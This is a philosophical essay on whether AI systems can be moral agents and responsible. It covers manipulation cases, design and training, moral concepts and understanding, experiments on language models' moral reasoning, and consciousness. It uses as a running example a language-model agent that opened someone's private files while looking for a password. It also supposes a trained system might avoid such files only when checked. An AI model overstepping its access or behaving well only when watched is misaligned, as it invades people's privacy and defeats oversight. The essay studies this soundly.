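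Derk Pereboom's case of Plum complicates this view. In one version, neuroscientists rewire Plum shortly before he kills a man called White. In another, they program him at the start of his life to reason in an often selfish way, and decades later this leads him to kill White. Pereboom argues that it would be arbitrary to blame Plum only in the second version, since the length of time between the intervention and the killing cannot matter. Fischer can answer that it matters whether Plum had a mechanism of his own before the scientists intervened.

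Others look for the difference in Ernie's relation to Diana. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes Herdova's suggestion that Ernie is Diana's tool, whereas ordinary people in a deterministic world are nobody's tools. A person is more likely to count as a tool if someone else covertly ensures that they act in a certain way, or has an interest in their doing so. Many machines are tools by these criteria, but so is a courier whom a smuggler tricks into carrying drugs. The courier is excused because she didn't know what was in the parcel, and Ernie lacks that excuse because he knows what he is doing.

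### Gudmunsen on design

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives the most detailed historical answer for machines. On this account, designing something means intentionally creating or modifying physical material so that the result has a function. Gudmunsen thinks most designed agents cannot be responsible, but that this depends on how people design them.

The argument uses Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea that the causal source of an action is the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable relation to it. If you decide to go home and go, your decision is usually the source, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper is the source.

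Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a pothole could be the causal source of a crash for which a distracted driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen therefore considers only causal sources that involve other agents, and proposes a condition called Agentless Sources. Under this condition, an agent is not autonomous with respect to an action, and cannot be responsible for it, if the action's causal source is another agent's action. The other agent need not intend the result. If Diana foresaw that implanting the zygote would also change how Mary behaved, she would have manipulated Mary too, even without aiming to.

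Gudmunsen thinks that ordinary people satisfy this condition for most of what they do. Parents decide to conceive a child, but her dispositions are shaped by genetic mixing and evolution, which are not agents. A cult that indoctrinates a child from birth may be the source of so much of her conduct that she is not responsible in general. A typical machine is in a similar position to the indoctrinated child. It would have acted differently if its designers had wanted it to, and if conditions had been different, they would have changed the design to get the same result.

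Designers could avoid this by letting a process they do not control shape the machine. Gudmunsen doubts that picking desires at random would produce a coherent agent, and prefers to let artificial organisms evolve. In a later article, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

| Who holds the view | Beth, rewired as an adult | Ernie, designed from the start | A machine with human-like capacities |
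|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson | Responsible | Responsible | Can be responsible |
| Fischer | Not responsible | Responsible | Can be responsible, if the mechanism is its own |
| Gudmunsen | Not responsible | Not responsible | Can be responsible, if its makers are not the source of most of its conduct |

The entries for machines under Frankfurt, Watson and Fischer are inferences from their views about people.

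Agentless Sources has an awkward consequence. Suppose Beth gets her new values from a freak electrical field rather than from scientists. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then be autonomous. But if a scientist had set up the field, she would not be, even if the same thing happened in her brain and she never learned of the scientist. The scientist's involvement gives us someone else to blame, but it is unclear why it should change what we may think of Beth.

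### Judging a character without asking where it came from

How much an agent's history matters may depend on the kind of responsibility in question. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would cost time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, does the same thing for the same reasons. Travis's action is ruthless whether he became ruthless through a bad childhood or because evil neuroscientists interfered with him. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of Tesber.

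Altehenger and colleagues are concerned only with whether conduct reflects badly on an agent and so merits disapproval, which philosophers call attributability. They reply to Hakli and Mäkelä that manipulation cases usually concern whether an agent deserves to suffer from blame, and that a machine might never deserve that. The distinction is helpful, since someone who learns that neuroscientists manipulated Travis may want to spare him punishment and still call him ruthless. But we can call a guard dog vicious, whoever trained it, without holding it to moral standards. Altehenger and colleagues do not think it would be a decisive objection if their account made some animals blameworthy in this sense, and to that extent the account describes something less than moral agency.

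They also argue that Tesber's conduct is due to its lack of a desire not to kill, because it could easily have had that desire. Its designers could have implanted it, or Tesber could have learned it. A toddler could not so easily have had such a sophisticated desire. This reverses Hakli and Mäkelä's reasoning, since a designer's power over Tesber now helps to make Tesber blameworthy. That is a strange reason to blame the taxi, because its designers could most easily have given it the desire.

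### Programming, training and upbringing

Johnson says that a learning program learns as its programmers made it learn, which treats training as an indirect form of programming. The programmers do determine how the program learns, but not everything it learns. Two copies of the same program will acquire different skills if they play different games. Children also learn with brains they did not choose, and this does not make what they learn someone else's.

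A programmer can write a rule that blocks access to private files. Developers who train a system choose only the examples and rewards, and more than one internal rule may earn the same score. A system rewarded for finishing tasks without opening private files might learn to leave them alone, or to do so only when something checks.

Gudmunsen thinks that this makes no difference for existing systems, because their designers are still the source of what they do. That seems right about the traits that developers set out to produce. If they wanted a polite model and would have kept training it until it was polite, its politeness depends on their wishes much as Ernie's action depends on Diana's. The case where the language-model agent opened private files is different if its developers were trying to prevent such things. They would then have wanted a different action and failed to get it, whereas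 Diana would have got a different action from Ernie if she had wanted one.

Gudmunsen does not require intention, so the developers could still be the source by accident. Suppose they trained the system a hundred times with the same careless reward, and it learned to open private files every time. Their choice of reward would then explain its conduct better than anything that happened in a particular run. If it learned this only occasionally, because of chance details of its training, they would be much weaker candidates for the source. So the same act might be autonomous in one system and not in another, depending on how reliably the developers' choices led to it.

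Parents also use rewards and punishments, and often hope to pass on their values. But a child has inherited tendencies that nobody picked, and these can defeat her parents' plans. Developers can train many versions of a model and keep the one they like best, which parents cannot do with a child. Developers can also retrain a model whenever its conduct displeases them. Merely having this power does not excuse the model, just as the unused device in John's brain does not excuse John. Repeated retraining, however, would bring the model's conduct closer to the developers' wishes and make its situation more like Ernie's.

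Hakli and Mäkelä also say that robots cannot shed the attitudes their makers gave them. People cannot shed all of theirs either, such as a liking for sugar. But someone whose parents taught her to despise her neighbours can get to know them, realise that her parents were wrong, and stop. A language model with fixed parameters may also treat the neighbours differently if someone points out the mistake, but it will start its next task with the old attitude unless the system stores the correction.

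## Moral concepts, moral reasons and moral understanding

An agent could choose freely, with values of its own, and still have no idea that anything is right or wrong. The three-year-old is close to this position. She hits her brother on purpose and for a reason, so she must lack something specifically moral. Semler thinks that, besides being able to act, a moral agent must have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why acts are right or wrong. Someone who thinks a moral agent must also be conscious can still accept this list.

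### Moral concepts

On Semler's account, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. A moral agent needs the concept of wrongness, and probably others that people use in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality, but it does not need a correct moral theory.

Having a concept takes more than sometimes using a word correctly. Semler suggests that an agent must be able to combine the concept freely with others, which philosophers call the generality constraint. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. By the same test, a girl who can think that her brother was unfair to her should be able to think that she was unfair to him, though she may be able to complain about him well before she can accept that she was unfair.

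Semler adds that a moral agent must plausibly be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. A school might forbid both hitting and wearing hats indoors. If the head teacher dropped both rules, there would be nothing wrong with wearing a hat, but hitting would still hurt someone and would still be wrong. A child who thinks that both rules matter only because adults enforce them has the concept of a rule but not of a moral wrong.

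Semler says that toddlers can act but are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. This may be too simple for a three-year-old, who probably knows that hitting hurts and that this is part of why she shouldn't do it. If she can partly grasp a moral concept, she can presumably be a partial moral agent, which would explain why we scold her but do not hold her fully responsible.

### Responding to moral reasons

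Semler divides this capacity into three abilities and illustrates the first two with a man called Aleks, who can walk home by a short path or a long one. If he takes the short path, he will injure a bystander. Aleks must notice the injury and see that it is morally relevant. He must also count it as a reason against the short path. And he must be able to change course, taking the long path because of the bystander when he would otherwise have taken the short one.

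A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who firmly believes that he should not cause pain may fail to notice that he is causing it, because he has trouble reading faces. A clerk may recognize that a rule treats a customer unjustly, see this as a reason to bend the rule, and still be unable to bring himself to do it.

The ability to change course also includes not changing it for bad reasons. In Semler's example, a woman has to divide money between two people. She should divide it differently if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other, but not if she learns that one was born on a Tuesday. An agent whose decisions depended on which weekday someone was born on would not be responding to moral reasons.

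Keshet denies that language models recognise reasons as reasons, even when they write out their reasoning before answering. In one technique, a program generates several lines of reasoning and chooses the most frequent answer. Keshet says that the model does not thereby understand the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse one of them. This is a fair objection to that technique, because the program counts answers without weighing the reasons for them. The objection is weaker for a single line of reasoning, where a consideration that the model writes down early may change its conclusion.

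### Understanding why an act is wrong

A hotel porter might never have grasped why other people's privacy or safety matters, and instead follow a rulebook that tells him which facts to look for, how much weight to give each of them, and what to do. He never enters a room when there is a "do not disturb" sign on the door. Semler uses a case like this to show that someone could recognise moral reasons, weigh them and act on them without understanding them. If a guest behind a closed door called for help and the rulebook did not cover this, the porter would walk past.

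A longer book would have told him to go in, but it would not have given him understanding. Semler explains what is missing using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills lists as necessary for understanding why something is so. Suppose a man reads his flatmate's diary while she is out. This is wrong because she wrote it for herself and did not want anybody else to read it. Listening through the wall while she talks to her doctor would be a similar wrong.

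| Hills's ability | What the man must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow his flatmate when she tells him why he shouldn't have read the diary |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell a friend why it was wrong without repeating her phrases |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Learn that she wants nobody to read the diary, and conclude that reading it would be wrong |
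| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Learn that she believes nobody can hear her call, and conclude that listening would be wrong |
| Give the right reason for the conclusion | Learn that reading the diary was wrong, and give her wish for privacy as the reason, not the risk of tearing a page |
| Give the right reason for a similar conclusion | Learn that listening to the call was wrong, and explain that she thought she was speaking in private |

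If the porter's book had a chapter on diaries, he could probably produce correct answers about the diary, but he could not answer questions about the telephone call. The abilities that involve a similar case therefore best distinguish understanding from memory. The three-year-old may follow her father when he says that hitting hurts her brother, and even repeat it, but she would probably find it harder to work out for herself that hiding his favourite bear is wrong for a similar reason.

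Other philosophers think that Hills's list demands too little or too much. Wallach and Vallor say that a moral agent must have a rich, embodied understanding of moral life, but Semler points out that most humans may lack this. Sliwa objects that such lists confuse understanding with being able to explain it, since we sometimes know that an act is wrong and cannot say why. A test that relies on explanations may therefore underestimate people's understanding and overestimate that of language models, which produce fluent explanations more easily than most people do.

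The porter's case also raises the question of what understanding is necessary for. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from fully fledged moral agents, who can also be responsible for them. It seems natural to say that the porter did wrong when he ignored the call for help, but it is less clear that he deserves blame if he was never able to see why it mattered.

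### Psychopaths

Some psychopaths may know well what other people think is wrong. Aaltola, whose argument Semler discusses, distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On the account Aaltola relies on, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Aaltola takes this as evidence that moral agency requires affective empathy but not cognitive empathy.

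Semler thinks other explanations fit psychopaths equally well. They may be bad moral agents who understand that cruelty is wrong but are cruel anyway, or who are not motivated to avoid it. If they are not moral agents, this may be because they govern themselves poorly in general, which would affect how they respond to reasons of every kind.

A clever psychopath might have all six of Hills's abilities, so they cannot be used to choose between these explanations. Suppose an anthropologist studies a community where it is taboo to point at the moon. After a few years she can explain the taboo, say which new gestures would break it, and give the reason that members would give. But she does not regard the taboo as a reason for her not to point. A psychopath might understand cruelty in the same way, as something other people object to.

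If so, he can notice another person's pain and explain the rule, but he can't take that pain as a reason. It is hard to tell from outside whether he is unable to do this or just doesn't, and he is clearly to blame only if he is able. The same doubt arises about a language model that has learned from text what people call wrong.

### Can anyone write morality down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that robots cannot in principle replicate moral judgement. Their argument, which Semler summarises, can be set out like this:

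1. A robot can deliberate morally only if someone can program moral deliberation into it.
2. Programming it would require codifying morality, that is, reducing it to rules.
3. Nobody can codify morality.
4. Therefore, a robot cannot deliberate morally.

The third premise is plausible. The rule "Do not lie" needs an exception for surprise parties, and that exception needs its own exception for a guest with a weak heart. People handle such cases by using judgement rather than a longer list of rules, and someone who has only the list, like the porter, can get them wrong.

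Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine need not follow a moral rulebook. The reply has become stronger since 2015. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that many people once expected machines to gain moral understanding only if someone programmed a moral theory into them or if they learned values from people's choices. Instead, developers trained networks on huge amounts of text and then on human feedback, without writing down the rule about surprise parties, and this was enough for at least some moral reasoning.

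A defender of the argument could answer that a trained network is still a program. If its parameters, a very long list of numbers, count as a codification of morality, the second premise still applies to the network. But the third premise is then much harder to believe. Every short list of rules fails, but that does not show that no computation could track what is right. If our brains compute our moral judgements, some computation already tracks what is right at least as well as we do.

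Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even a robot that always reached the right decision would not reach it for the right reasons. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer only to get into the newspapers has done the right thing, but not because the swimmer's life matters. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later attributed the robot's inability to act for reasons to its lack of consciousness. Semler answers that if an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason. This is persuasive if the agent has that belief and that desire, so whether it applies to language models depends largely on whether their answers come from such beliefs and desires.

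### Telling competence from correct-looking answers

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, May and colleagues distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language, where competence is the underlying knowledge that explains what a speaker says. A model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem.

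Haas and colleagues suggest testing models on strange cases unlikely to appear in their training data, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. They also recommend varying one detail of a case at a time, including both morally relevant and irrelevant details. A model should judge a lie differently if it protects a surprise party, but not if someone tells it in spring. This in effect tests whether a model can change its judgment when it should, and it is harder to pass by imitation than a single question.

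The experiment most favourable to the models mainly concerns moral concepts and the ability to notice relevant features. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of moral dilemmas, each with 10 to 30 criteria that philosophers wrote for judging an analysis of it. Models that wrote an ordinary answer to a dilemma met only about 60–75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, and used another language model to check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each list.

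On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points, compared with between 68.2% and 71.9% for the same models' ordinary answers. Across 11 models and another 100 dilemmas, the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests underestimated the models, partly because nobody puts every relevant consideration into a single answer.

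The results for small models weaken this conclusion. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. If a small, older model does as well as a frontier model, the task probably doesn't require much moral skill. A list can include "consider the effects on the family" for almost any dilemma, and the judge only has to find the philosopher's point somewhere in it. The experiment is good evidence that models know which considerations people raise, but weaker evidence that they can tell which matter most in a given case.

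### Noticing what matters

Most dilemmas in such tests come with the moral features already picked out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond when they have to identify these features themselves. They compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with members of the public. Each model and person listed the morally relevant features of a case, how much each feature mattered and why, an overall judgement, and any further information that would help. Other members of the public then compared pairs of answers without being shown a right answer.

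The first experiment used 590 assessors and 12 cases from published datasets. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human respondents at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any question. GPT-4o had the biggest advantage in identifying features, with about a 58% chance that an assessor would prefer its answer to a human one.

The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. With 586 new assessors, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the public in the first experiment, now had only about a 41% chance of being preferred. There were no significant differences in how well the models gave reasons for the features they identified, or in how clearly they reached a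 conclusion.

This suggests that some of the models were weaker at noticing reasons than at handling them. The comparison was also demanding, because it used the best human answer to each case, not a typical one. However, professional philosophers' answers did no better than the public's. Either philosophers have no special skill with everyday cases, or the assessors could not recognise it, in which case their verdicts on the models are less reliable too. Each experiment had only 12 cases, and all six models are now old.

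### Changing course for the right reasons

Responsiveness to reasons also requires that moral judgments stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, they gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the dilemmas, they preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, and they tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

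404 Media gives an example of the second bias. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You are asked whether you would leave the call to help, and whether you would stay on the call and not help. Someone who answers "no" to both has not expressed a view about what to do.

A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas and found both biases again. A third found them in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the last study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases, but the original version and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, that the attempt to make the model behave well as a chatbot had induced the biases.

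A consistent "no" could mean several things. The model might be drawn to the word, to the place where it appears on the page, or to rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these in 1.35 million trials with ten newer models. Each of the 20 dilemmas had one course that did more good by harming someone or breaking a rule, and one that kept the rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the first course when endorsing it requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing it requires a "no". Then:

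stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

A model that always favours the first course has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its bias is 0. A model that says "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. If we asked the second model only whether it opposes the first course, it would seem to favour that course firmly.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, so it would have failed the usual test. Of this bias, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed the usual test, with an apparent bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a tendency of +0.42 to affirm whatever the question proposed.

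Huang also asked the models to rate the two courses on numerical scales, in 24 equivalent ways. Each model's ratings were fairly stable, typically varying by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and largely agreed with the decisions it stated in free text. So the models seem to have steady views about these dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format hides. Cheung and colleagues' results therefore do not rule out judgement behind a model's answers. But when a program has to approve or reject something, its "yes" or "no" is the decision, so a steady view is of little use unless it controls that answer.

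Other irrelevant details also affect models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas that mentioned protected attributes, the kind covered by discrimination laws, and found significant biases in every model. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Irrelevant details can affect human judgement too, but a judge whose sentences depended on how the clerk numbered the cases would not be responding to the reasons, however good her written opinions were.

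### Explanations and choices

Research on moral understanding has to rely heavily on what models write about their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models on a six-stage scale of moral development. Explanations at the lower stages appeal to things like punishment, and those at the highest appeal to general principles. Adults mostly give reasons at stage 4, which concerns law and social order. All 13 models mostly gave reasons at stages 5 and 6, and they did so more consistently across dilemmas than people usually do.

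Some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. If a model recommends obeying a rule to avoid trouble and then defends this by appealing to human dignity, the defence does not explain the choice. Hills's list requires the right explanation, and an explanation that would accompany almost any choice cannot be right for all of them. People also rationalise, so a mismatch does not prove that a model understands nothing. But it does mean that an impressive explanation is poor evidence of understanding unless the model would have chosen differently without the reason it gives.

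Semler's thesis, which predates most of these experiments, concludes that AI systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. The later results support a more mixed conclusion. Models seem to have much of what it takes to possess moral concepts, and they can apply these concepts to cases described to them. They are less reliable at noticing moral reasons unprompted and at acting on those reasons alone.

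The language-model agent needs these abilities when it comes across the private files. If its user asked whether reading someone's files without permission is wrong, it would probably say yes, explain why, and extend the explanation to diaries and telephone calls. But nobody raised the question while it was looking for a password, and nothing among the file names and error messages marked the owner's privacy as relevant.

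## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Suppose the language-model agent had noticed that the private folder belonged to somebody, counted this as a reason to leave it alone, and understood why it was a reason. Many philosophers would still say that the agent was not a moral agent, because it felt nothing. By this they mean that it lacked phenomenal consciousness, as a philosophical zombie does. They do not claim that feeling is enough for moral agency, since the three-year-old has strong feelings about her toy but is not yet a full moral agent.

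### Himma's argument from accountability

Himma defended this requirement in 2009 by asking what accountability involves. He starts from two abilities that philosophers generally regard as necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is the ability to choose one's acts freely. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, and the man lashes out, he has not freely chosen to do so. The other is knowledge of right and wrong. For Himma this includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the wrongness of harming people who have done nothing to warrant it, and seeing which facts bring a principle into play. Neither description mentions consciousness, but he argues that both abilities presuppose it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

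1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Only something that can choose freely and knows right from wrong is accountable in this way.
3. Both abilities involve deliberation, and only a being capable of conscious reasoning can deliberate.
4. Holding something accountable involves praise, blame, reward and punishment, which make sense only for a being that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
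5. Therefore, a moral agent must be conscious.

Premises 3 and 4 support the conclusion independently, so a critic has to answer both.

Himma supports premise 3 by saying that the concept of deliberation presupposes conscious reasoning. Deliberation does require access consciousness, which means having information available for comparison. A woman choosing between two job offers, for example, must have the salaries and commutes in mind to compare them. But a zombie also has access consciousness, so Himma needs the stronger claim that comparing the offers must feel like something, and the concept of deliberation doesn't obviously include that. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that only access consciousness matters for responsibility, but Madva (2019) disputes this in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*.

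Himma writes, in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, that it is "conceptually impossible to reward or punish something that is not conscious". He may be right if punishing someone means making them suffer. But we can blame people whom we cannot punish, such as dictators who died peacefully. We also blame a con man who has never felt ashamed. Himma could reply that both were conscious when they did wrong. That is true, but if blame doesn't require that punishment or shame be possible, premise 4 no longer explains why consciousness matters.

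Premise 4 has a practical consequence for weapons. Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots" that if a sophisticated military robot caused a wrongful death, there might be nobody it would be appropriate to punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explains the worry that the programmers, the commanders and the machine would all lack moral responsibility for the death. This may be a good reason not to use such robots, but it shows only that punishing a robot might achieve nothing, not that a robot couldn't do wrong.

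### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tries to say what a being without feelings would be missing. She imagines creatures that behave just as human moral agents do. They give to charity, protect vulnerable people, betray their friends and insult strangers, but they feel no pain, empathy or guilt. These creatures could do a great deal of good and harm, but so can the weather. Véliz argues that they would not be moral agents:

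1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
4. Therefore, a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

The third premise is the controversial one. Véliz thinks that the "values" of a machine without feelings would just be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without sentiments. When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, and this helps to stop us. A general sense of pleasure and pain is enough for this, so someone who has never given birth can still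 sympathise with a woman in labour.

Véliz also mentions evidence that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be. This is only weak support for her view. We can learn little about a being that feels nothing from a correlation among people who all feel something, and psychopaths differ from other people in many ways that could explain their callousness.

Some of her remarks about machines fit the programs of 2021 better than current ones. She says that we cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. A language model, however, may well change its recommendation when a user points out something it overlooked. The model may not have grasped the reason as a person would, but we can no longer rule out that it has by saying that arguments have no effect on it.

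The zombie creates a problem for Véliz's appeal to Hume. By stipulation, its body works exactly as a human body does, so the same nerve signals and muscle contractions lift its foot. If such a creature is possible, feeling isn't needed to produce the movement. Véliz can reply that without feeling, the zombie's goal is not its own, and she does say that a zombie cannot endorse a goal because it cannot feel that it approves of it. But this differs from Hume's claim, which was about what moves people to act, and it needs its own argument because people often endorse their goals without feeling much. Someone who has decided on reflection to keep paying into a pension has endorsed that goal, even if she feels little about it.

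Parthemore and Whitby require more of a moral agent than Himma or Véliz do. In their 2014 work, a moral agent must be aware of itself, have a suitable body and be, in some substantive sense, alive. It must also belong to a culture with moral practices, have sophisticated concepts and a well-developed grasp of moral reasons, and be able to communicate its moral agency to others. They consider it irrelevant whether the agent was manufactured. The requirement of life is hard to justify if an agent meets all the others. If an old friend turned out to be an android with feelings like ours, we would still blame him for breaking a promise.

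### Semler's reply

Semler imagines that engineers have asked philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give the robot any ability except consciousness. She goes through the abilities a moral agent needs and asks whether any of them requires consciousness.

The robot must be able to act intentionally, so it needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs don't seem to require feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Wanting something often has a feel, but Thea can want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. On the popular view that Semler cites, a desire is a state whose function is to combine with beliefs to produce action. Some philosophers instead tie desire to pleasure. Semler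 replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the wanting, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so these examples show only that a conscious being can have beliefs and desires that it doesn't feel. A critic might say that Kaitlyn's state counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind. But a zombie could also bring such a state to mind, in the sense of using it to answer a question. The critic would have to explain why the answer must come with a feeling for the state to count as a belief.

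The robot also needs moral concepts, and pain is the most difficult of these. Semler accepts that a robot that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. But nobody has the whole of any concept, and she thinks the robot could have enough of this one. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. When we think about someone else's pain, we also apply the concept without feeling that pain ourselves.

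Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He gives the analogy of a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but on his view she can't grasp why some colours are calming, because this depends on how they look. Semler answers that it would be too strict to deny that the woman has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people and find out why from neuroscience. Semler seems right that she has the concept, but a defender of Rodogno could still say that there is something about blue she doesn't understand.

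Semler argues that whether an agent responds to moral reasons depends on whether it gets the relevant information and uses it, not on how it gets it. People often recognise someone's pain through sympathy, but a robot might recognise it from the pain's effects on the brain. Feelings also lead us astray. Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect their decisions. Semler thinks that if we learned that a woman had made a series of good moral decisions without any feeling influencing them, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

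Véliz would object that this woman can feel, even if she didn't on these occasions, and so knows what is at stake for other people. That objection is about moral understanding, and Semler thinks the robot could understand why acts are wrong through cognitive empathy, without sharing anyone's feelings. Following an explanation, or applying it to a similar case, does not seem to require feeling.

The robot might have all of these abilities and still not care about anyone. Semler replies that moral motivation need not depend on feeling. Few philosophers think that people do good only for the pleasure it brings them, and Kantians think that we should follow the moral law whatever we feel. The robot could want other people to be well off, and its desires might even concern others more than itself, since it would not enjoy getting what it wanted for itself.

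This last answer depends heavily on what a desire is. If a desire is just a state that produces action, the robot can have one for other people's good. If the state must also matter to the robot, Véliz's question still needs an answer, because it is not clear how anything could matter to a being for which nothing is pleasant or unpleasant. Semler's comparison with Kantians does not settle this, because although Kant thought duty could move a person who felt no inclination to do it, he had in mind people who were capable of feeling.

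### A minimum of felt experience

The rest of Semler's case has the same difficulty. Her examples all concern people who lack some particular experience and understand it anyway. A man can understand that the way his colleagues treat women matters morally, although he has never been a woman at work. People who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters. But all of these people have had other experiences, so Véliz can accept every example and say that they understand because each of them has felt something good or bad.

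Semler calls this the idea that moral understanding needs a kernel of experience. She replies that the kernel doesn't explain the understanding. Mel has felt sad, but she would be wrong to think she therefore understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for saying so. We cannot imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we still understand that its suffering is bad. Semler also cites Lidal Dror, who argues that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than exactly what the hurt feels like.

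Mel's friend might rightly say that Mel has no idea what depression is like, because sadness is a poor guide to it. But someone who had never felt bad at all would presumably have an even poorer guide. The example shows that some experience of suffering is not enough to understand depression, not that we could understand it without any. The octopus example is no better, since we may think an octopus's suffering is bad precisely because we know what it is to suffer.

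People born unable to feel physical pain also raise a problem for Véliz's claim that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experiential knowledge of pain. They have to learn from others that a burn hurts, but it would be absurd to excuse one of them for burning somebody on purpose. Véliz can reply that they have felt grief and disappointment, which give them a sense of what it is to be hurt. If so, the experience that matters can be quite unlike the harm the agent has to understand, and it becomes harder to say what the experience contributes that a careful study of how people react to pain would not.

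Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why it is not enough to know that pain is bad without having felt it, and how knowing what pain feels like would help an agent understand morality more broadly. One might answer the first question by saying that a robot could only take it on trust that pain is bad, much as an anthropologist reports that pointing at the moon is taboo. But the robot would know more than the anthropologist's readers do, because it could see that people in agony will give up almost anything to end it, and this seems to be a large part of what makes agony bad.

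### Blame and emotion

Semler names P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker as philosophers whose theories of responsibility give emotion a central place. On Strawson's account, holding people responsible means being open to feelings such as resentment and gratitude in response to the good or ill will they show us. We resent a driver who seems to splash us on purpose, but our resentment fades if we learn that his steering failed.

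Véliz argues that machines cannot show ill will because they feel no malice or contempt. Yet much of what we resent involves no such feeling. A landlord who leaves his tenants without heating may never think about them, and we blame him for that lack of concern. A stove lacks concern for them too, so the landlord is blameworthy only because he is capable of concern. Whether a being without feelings could be capable of concern depends again on what desires are.

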